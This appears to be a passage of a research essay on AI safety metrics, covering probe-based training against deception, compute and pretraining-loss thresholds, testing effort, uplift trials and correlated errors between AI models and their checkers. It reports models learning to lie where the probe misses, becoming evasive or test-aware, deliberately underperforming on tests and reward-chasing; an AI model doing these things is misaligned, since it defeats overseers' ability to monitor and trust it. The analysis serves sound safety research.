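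The experiment imitates a company that relies on cheap human labellers, who prefer the deceptive answer when they don't know it is false. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples. When it flagged an answer, an expensive labeller checked it. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that escaped detection 2 points, and a lie that the probe caught −1. If the probe catches a share d of lies, an average lie is worth more than the truth when

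```
2 × (1 − d) − d > 1,     that is, when d < 1/3
```

One might expect a probe that catches 57% of lies to be good enough. In practice, the result depended on the training method as well as the probe:

| How the model learns | Lies the probe caught before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tries out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Tries out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
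| Learns from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

With the weaker probe, an average lie was worth only 0.29 points, yet the model lied almost all the time. The average is misleading because a model that tries many answers can learn to give the ones that score well. The detection rate on ordinary lies therefore overestimated how well the probe would work after training. Learning from fixed pairs gives the model fewer chances to find such answers, and it kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Penalising the model for moving away from an honest starting version also helped. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero.

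In these experiments, undetected lies always earned more than the truth, yet some of the models became honest anyway, so an incentive to deceive does not guarantee deception. But honesty depended on an accurate probe or a limited search, and Soares is worried about systems that search much more widely. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, all the models had already received some honesty training, and the data came from a single source. Cundy and Gleave expect probes to become more accurate as models grow, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses. They could not check whether honesty made the answers less useful, because their data did not measure quality.

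Simpler fixes had modest effects on the MASK test. Ren and colleagues tried instructing two Llama 2 models to be honest and, separately, adjusting the models' internal activity. Honesty scores rose by between 6.6% and 13.1%, but the models still lied in many cases.

A newer approach tries to make misbehaviour easier to see instead of penalising it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward written reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answer. The reward needs no monitor and no examples labelled as deceptive, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to satisfy a detector. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, and made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without that damage. However, the reward does not guarantee honest reasoning, because a fluent justification for a false report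 can also help a reader predict that report.

### Lever, surrogate or trigger

Deception is currently a poor surrogate because nobody has trial-level evidence that connects it to severe harm. Training can also improve a model's deception score without making it less deceptive, by making it more evasive or better at recognising tests. A company should not treat an improved score as a reason to relax its other safeguards.

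Deception is more promising as a variable to control, especially for harms that depend on misleading developers. Controlling it makes most sense when a company can change the incentive to deceive, or when it has a detector that catches more than 90% of lies and a training method that limits the model's search for lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. The company still needs to control other variables to address harm from error, misuse and badly chosen goals.

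Deception works best as a trigger for extra protection, because a trigger only has to identify cases that need it. Suppose half of a company's new models are dangerous, and a staged test finds deception in 40% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A model that deceives in the test then has an 89% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes still has a 39% chance, so passing is only weak evidence that it is safe.

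If the company retrains the model until the test no longer finds deception, it has made the trigger a training target, and the test is likely to be less reliable in future. It would do better to restrict the model's access, look for the cause of the deception and check the repair with a test not used in the retraining. It also needs triggers that do not depend on deception, since an honest model may still be able to cause severe harm by mistake or if a criminal uses it.

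## Capability thresholds and what to measure them by

A capability threshold is a trigger that works whether or not a model is honest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the typical example of a model being able to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers and regulators can't test this by letting people build weapons, so they rely on easier measurements, which form a chain.

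```
training compute
   |      <--- better algorithms and data
pretraining loss
   |      <--- reinforcement learning, effort spent on testing
test scores
   |      <--- the user's skill, help available without the model
uplift
   |      <--- number of attackers, remaining steps, defences
harm
```

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. The notes on the right list other influences that enter at each link.

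These influences accumulate along the chain. If each variable predicted the next with an R² of 0.6 across the four links, and nothing bypassed a link, training compute would predict harm with an R² of only 0.13. Unlike the other variables, test scores indicate ability but cause nothing themselves, so a model that deliberately does badly on a test is no less dangerous.

### Training compute as a first filter

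The case for compute is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while there is still time to prepare safeguards. The calculation takes little effort, and a company that rents out computers can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Cheating is hard because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford the largest training runs.

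Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine further, and to base most safeguards on tests of those models' abilities.

Several laws already use compute in roughly this way. Heim and Koessler describe the first two rules in the table, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the threshold for the two state laws.

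| Rule | Operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10^26 | Notify the government, share results of safety tests, secure the model |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers of frontier models |

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let developers build more capable models with less compute, and a model can also gain ability from extra computing while it answers, which isn't counted in training compute. She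 cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Parameter count isn't the same as compute, though. A small model trained on far more text can use as many operations as a large one, so these comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker also overlooks what a threshold is for. A poor measure of risk may still be good enough for deciding which models to examine.

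Their reply depends on the filter catching the dangerous models, and by late 2026 there was reason to doubt that it would. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than growth in compute has.

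Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the threshold, but only gradually. They also recommended counting only pretraining, since later training typically added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Counting later training would not have brought these Claude models over the threshold because, according to a forum post (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic's figure already includes it.

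Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, although it expects to be affected more than most of its competitors.

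Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, so a threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 would by then catch roughly the same level of ability as the old one does today. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures. A percentile doesn't need constant revision, but it measures how a model ranks rather than how dangerous it is. If 20 of a year's 50 models were dangerous and the threshold picked out the top 10%, regulators would examine five models and miss at least 15 dangerous ones.

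Compute also matters for enforcing agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development assume that inspectors could find any dangerous project by watching the large computing centres. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines these proposals, because smaller, unmonitored centres might be enough for a dangerous project. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models and that the strongest ones may well have used more compute. If the most dangerous abilities still take more than 10^26 operations, watching the largest centres remains useful for now.

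### What pretraining loss measures

Text reaches a model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

```
loss        =  −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the earlier tokens)
perplexity  =  e^loss
```

A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

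In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and unlike an ordinary test, it stays informative when models get nearly everything right. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

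Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to monitoring written reasoning. He expects transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know which ones.

OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model already had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate METR found, the company would reach the range in two and a half to four months. But OpenAI measured all this on a small sample of its own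 code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts that it is.

Even a perfectly measured loss would be hard to turn into a threshold for a specific danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who wanted to act before a model could help with a biological weapon would not know which loss to set as the threshold.

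### Similar losses, different abilities

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

His evidence compares loss with a capability index that combines results from many tests. The reference notes *Epoch AI* explain that the research group of that name created the original index, and that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models:

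| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. This ranking does not depend on Anthropic's private tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives public scores of about 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the score on Epoch's public index rose from 126 to 152.

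The Claude models make it possible to compare changes in loss with changes in ability, much as the cancer researchers compared effects across trials. These differences come from the scores and losses in 机器之心's report:

| From | To | Fall in loss | Rise in capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 |
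| Fable 5.2 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each gained almost five points, but loss fell about five times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1. Over several years, the losses of Anthropic's models have fallen as their scores have risen, so loss is a good marker of long-term progress. But the size of a change in loss from one release to the next is a poor guide to how much more the finished model can do.

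Part of the mismatch may come from loss itself. Loss heavily penalises confident wrong answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 90% confident, while another answers 95% correctly and is always 99.9% confident. Their losses are 0.33 and 0.35 respectively, so choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the less accurate one.

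### How a developer could get round a limit on loss

Kaplan's second concern is Goodhart's law. A developer can make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how training ends, adding other objectives, or letting the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. The developer gives up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't buy a model for its low loss. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, since the developer has to either weaken the product or lie about it.

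Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. A developer could cheat just as well with a milder version, by training a model to give a probability of one in a trillion to one token in every 1,000. Those tokens alone would add about 0.028 to the average loss, roughly the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model (0.732).

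An auditor who examined the loss token by token would quickly find this trick. Larsen and colleagues also expect auditors to catch crude cheating, but they worry about honest changes that have the same effect. If a company switches from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, nobody can be certain whether it is gaming the limit.

A simpler problem in comparing companies is that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic too early. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this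 difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare such a set.

### Would a limit on loss make AI more dangerous?

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper models. The theory of fundamental causes describes this pattern, in which a new path replaces a blocked one, and here the new path might be worse. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in rewarding even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to such faulty tasks.

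Kaplan also offers early evidence that better pretraining makes models easier to align. Anthropic put four models through later training at about the same time, then scored their misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The scores fell from the smallest model to the largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. With only four models, this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, and Kaplan acknowledges that this may be part of why it behaved well.

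OpenAI's research on monitoring found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down, so a limit on loss might keep models easier to monitor. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would also improve the models that do the monitoring.

The dispute depends on how much extra reinforcement learning a limit on loss would cause. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to do a lot of it, so a limit would add only what they did because further pretraining was no longer an option. Neither company has published an estimate of that amount. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models might be good enough for further training to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, the limit could fail even if every developer obeyed it.

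Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods, a concern that Lorica (2026) attributes to Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting store of unused improvements an *overhang*. Progress could suddenly jump if somebody stole the methods or the companies dropped the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the delay has value and an overhang is harmful overall only if the later jump does more damage than the extra time prevented. They would prefer to restrict the search for better pretraining methods as well.

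Kaplan and Pachocki agree more than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies to test unreleased models. Neither has specified a combined limit precisely enough for anyone to check whether a developer has crossed it.

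### Testing effort and measured ability

A capability score depends on how hard the testers try. They can give a model more time to reason, let it make several attempts, write better instructions or supply it with tools. Evaluators call this *elicitation*. Epoch AI therefore lists its scores with the settings used, such as "high" for o3 and "64k thinking" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the publicly available ones, so Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 against 176.4) might shrink or disappear under equal conditions.

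On many reasoning tests, giving a model 100 times as much computing per question raises its score from about 20% to about 80%. If each tenfold increase has the same effect on the odds of success, the results look like this:

| Computing per question | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% |
| 10 units | 50% |
| 100 units | 80% |
| 1,000 units | 94% |

Suppose a company applies extra safeguards to any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. It spends one unit per task on testing, and the model scores 20%, below the threshold. The same model would reach 50% for a criminal who spent ten times as much per task, and would score far higher for one who spent 100 times as much. The company's test budget was too small to show this. Some models level off or improve more slowly as spending rises, so testers need to measure how each model's score changes with spending.

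Repeated attempts have a similar effect when success is easy to recognise. A model that breaks into a computer on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repetition helps less with a laboratory procedure, where finding out that an attempt has failed may take days and use up materials.

A threshold should therefore specify a testing budget based on what a determined attacker could spend, not on what is convenient for the testers. It also needs a margin, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

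Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each test, one with little elicitation and one with much more. It treats the low-elicitation forecast as the conservative one. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid overstating progress, but for a safety trigger the higher forecast is the cautious choice.

METR found that the capability index did not accelerate as sharply in 2026 as OpenAI's loss did. In December, METR hypothesised that this gap may arise partly because models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

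### From test scores to uplift

A model can answer every written question about a laboratory procedure while the person at the bench contaminates the sample. To find out whether a model helps people, researchers have to give it to some and withhold it from others. In the design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with or without a model, and the researchers compare how often the two groups succeed:

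```
uplift  =  success rate with the model  −  success rate without it
```

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence about novices than a test score, because the participants did the laboratory work themselves.

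The result doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and 10% of the people without AI completed the tasks. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the success rate to at least about 28%. It would probably have missed a doubling to 20%, which would matter a great deal if the tasks were steps towards a weapon.

The models also date from mid-2025, and the newest models are much stronger. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scores about 30 points more than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a bigger gap than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. A trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, so an uplift result will usually describe models that newer ones have already replaced. It can show that the older models' test scores overstated the practical danger, but not that a new model's far higher scores do too.

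The choice of comparison group matters as much as its size. If five successive models each raise novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, researchers who compare each model only with its predecessor will report a small uplift every time, although the total is 15 points. Comparing a new model with what people can already get is useful for deciding whether releasing it would make things worse, but measuring how much AI has changed the danger requires a comparison group without any AI.

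AI's effect on experts matters too. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, while ten experts attempt the same attack and AI raises theirs from 20% to 40%. Each group then carries out two more successful attacks on average. A trial with novices would not measure AI's effect on experts, and researchers would struggle to recruit enough experts for a separate trial.

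The strength of the last link, from uplift to harm, depends on the other steps an attacker must complete. A person who can grow a virus still has to obtain it, spread it and avoid being caught. If AI doubles the chance of success at a step that stops most attackers, it could nearly double the number of attacks, but if it helps only with a step they would have managed anyway, it leads to almost no additional attacks.

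### What triggers and limits require

A measure can be good enough for a trigger but not for a limit. Above all, a trigger must catch dangerous systems, even if it also flags many harmless ones. Suppose five out of 100 models are dangerous, examining a model costs £1 million, and each dangerous model that regulators miss causes £100 million of damage on average.

| Threshold | Models examined | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
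|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0 | £40 million |
| High | 8 | 1 | £108 million |

The low threshold is the better choice as long as missing a dangerous model costs more than £32 million, even though 35 of the 40 examinations find nothing.

Using filters in sequence makes misses more likely. If a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models and later tests catch 90% of those, the two together catch 81%. Better tests can't catch a model that the compute threshold missed, which is why Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for Heim and Koessler's scheme. A regulator could instead examine any model that crosses at least one of several thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones.

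A limit also has to be hard to game, because crossing it has serious consequences for a company, which therefore has every reason to stay just below it. A model's loss is a reasonable trigger if reaching the threshold only leads to more tests, since a developer then has little to gain from manipulating it. If loss were the sole basis of a limit, developers would have reason to use the tricks that Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues describe. A trigger can unintentionally become a limit if the safeguards it requires are so expensive that companies redesign their training to avoid them.

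Threshold rules should also account for measurement uncertainty. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 137, with an interval from 131 to 139. If the threshold were 138, a regulator who used only the best estimate would not apply the safeguards, but a cautious one who used the top of the interval would.

Companies face such decisions when they assess their own models. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google checks the model against *critical capability levels*, its version of capability thresholds, in areas including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google found that AI was taking over some parts of AI research, but people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly.

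An assessment can also be inconclusive, leaving a company unable to rule out that its model has reached a critical level. If the level is a trigger, that is enough reason to apply the safeguards. If the model turns out to be less capable, the company has lost some money and inconvenienced some users. If the level is a limit, what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. The company must stop if developers have to show that a model is below the level, but it can carry on if regulators have to show that the model is above it.

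## Correlated errors between AI systems and their checkers

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer may have a second AI system check its work. A mistake then causes harm only if the checker misses it. How often both systems fail on the same case depends on how often each one fails and how strongly their failures are correlated.

### The chance that both miss

Suppose one checker misses a share p1 of faults and another misses a share p2. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

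```
p1·p2 + ρ·√( p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2) )
```

The term before the plus sign is what independent checkers would miss, and the rest comes from the correlation. The formula also applies to an AI worker and its checker, where p1 is the share of tasks the worker gets wrong and p2 is the share of tasks on which the checker would accept a wrong answer.

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. A fault that gets past one of them therefore has a 55% chance of getting past the other. The company could improve the checkers or make them less alike:

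| Change | Each misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Halve both miss rates | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Cut the correlation | 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| Do both | 5% | 0.1 | 0.7% |

Here, cutting the correlation to 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate more than halving both individual miss rates does. Once the correlation is low, halving the miss rates helps more. Starting from a correlation of 0.1, halving them lowers the joint rate to 0.7%, while removing the remaining correlation lowers it only to 1%.

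Even a tiny correlation matters when misses are rare. If two checkers each miss one fault in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both would miss the same fault one time in a million. If their misses had a correlation of 0.01, this would happen about 11 times in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate was below one in a million, a company would need to test the checkers on about 3 million faults without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that lives depend on when failures have to be extremely rare.

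Doctors face the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses an equivalent formula for the patients whom both tests miss. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, independence is a reasonable assumption only if the tests rest on different biology, such as visible damage to organs for one and a microbe's genetic material for the other. Two AI checkers from different companies may be too similar to meet this condition, like two brands of the same blood test.

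### Why correlation is a poor target

A company could lower the correlation by choosing a worse checker. If one checker misses 10% of faults, another misses 30%, and their errors are uncorrelated, 3% of faults get past both. If each misses 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 2.8% get past both, so the more correlated pair is slightly safer.

The correlation can also rise without more mistakes getting through. Suppose an AI worker gets 10% of tasks wrong, its checker would accept a wrong answer on 10% of tasks, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. In every 100 tasks, the worker makes 10 mistakes on average and the checker catches 4.5 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 4.5, the worker gets 5.5% of tasks wrong and the checker misses every remaining mistake. The correlation rises to 0.72, but mistakes get through on 5.5% of tasks, the same as before.

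The same correlation can also imply different benefits from adding a second checker, depending on how often each one misses. If one checker misses 10% and the other 30%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.51, because they can't jointly miss more than the better one does. At that value, the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one misses. If both miss 10%, a correlation of 0.51 means the second still catches almost half of what the first misses.

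The quantity to control is therefore the joint miss rate. False alarms also need a limit, because a checker could bring that rate to zero by flagging everything.

### When many systems fail together

Correlated errors across separate deployments raise a different problem. For example, 100 hospitals might each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
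|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

Correlation between failures affects the long-run total damage when damage grows faster than the number of failures, but not when each failure does the same damage regardless of the others. Hospitals can take one another's patients when one or two of 100 systems are down, but not when all 100 are. Similarly, an insurer that can pay one claim a day may be unable to pay 100 at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that three companies supply about 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product that uses it.

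The opposite is true if a single failure is catastrophic. If one escaped agent were enough to cause a loss of control, 100 independent chances of failure would be far more dangerous than one shared chance. Requiring companies to use many different models could make simultaneous breakdowns less likely but a first escape more likely, so a government would have to decide which of the two it was trying to prevent.

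Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on the same system *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can be harmful even without a sudden breakdown. If every employer uses the same algorithm to rank applicants, the employers as a group may hire weaker applicants than if each had used its own judgement, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer.

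Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

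However, Kim and colleagues got a different result when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because favoured applicants could choose between several offers. Employers did best when each used one of the latest models, although those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. These results concern who gets which job, so they offer little reassurance about a fault that disables many systems at once.

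### Programs written independently

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and goes with the majority. Engineers had hoped the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

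Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 127 or so shared failures that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved students from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge, not the specification. They suggested that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave the subtler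 mistakes that many people make.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle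 through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still lowered the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but one very bad program accounts for much of this difference. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting easily corrects a fault that only one program has, but it can't correct one that two of the three share. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group of three failed 419, but at the 95th percentile the numbers were almost the same (429 for single programs and 419 for groups).

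Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

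Yet single-model groups were more reliable, solving 94% of problems compared with 91% for mixed groups. Their programs must have been better to begin with, since voting added so little. Anyone who chose groups for their independence would have chosen the less reliable ones.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests:

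| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They matter when a checker answers the question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the worker's. Suppose the worker gets 10% of questions wrong and the checker also gets 40% of those wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, 2.4% of all answers are mistakes the checker misses. If they matched only a third of the time, the figure would be 1.3%.

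AI judges also tend to give too much credit to models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of similarity that is 0 when two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers.

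The judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% correct against 41%). For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher ratings, even after adjustment for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish causation. A causal test would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

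Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

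```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2
```

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they were unanimous they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The panel scored 72.0%, barely more than its best member (71.8%). On a second set of questions, it scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%.

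People often disagreed about Kohli's questions, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable opinions. But the judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, so disagreement among people is not the main reason the number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product information, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when it is worth few independent votes.

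### Data, components and capability

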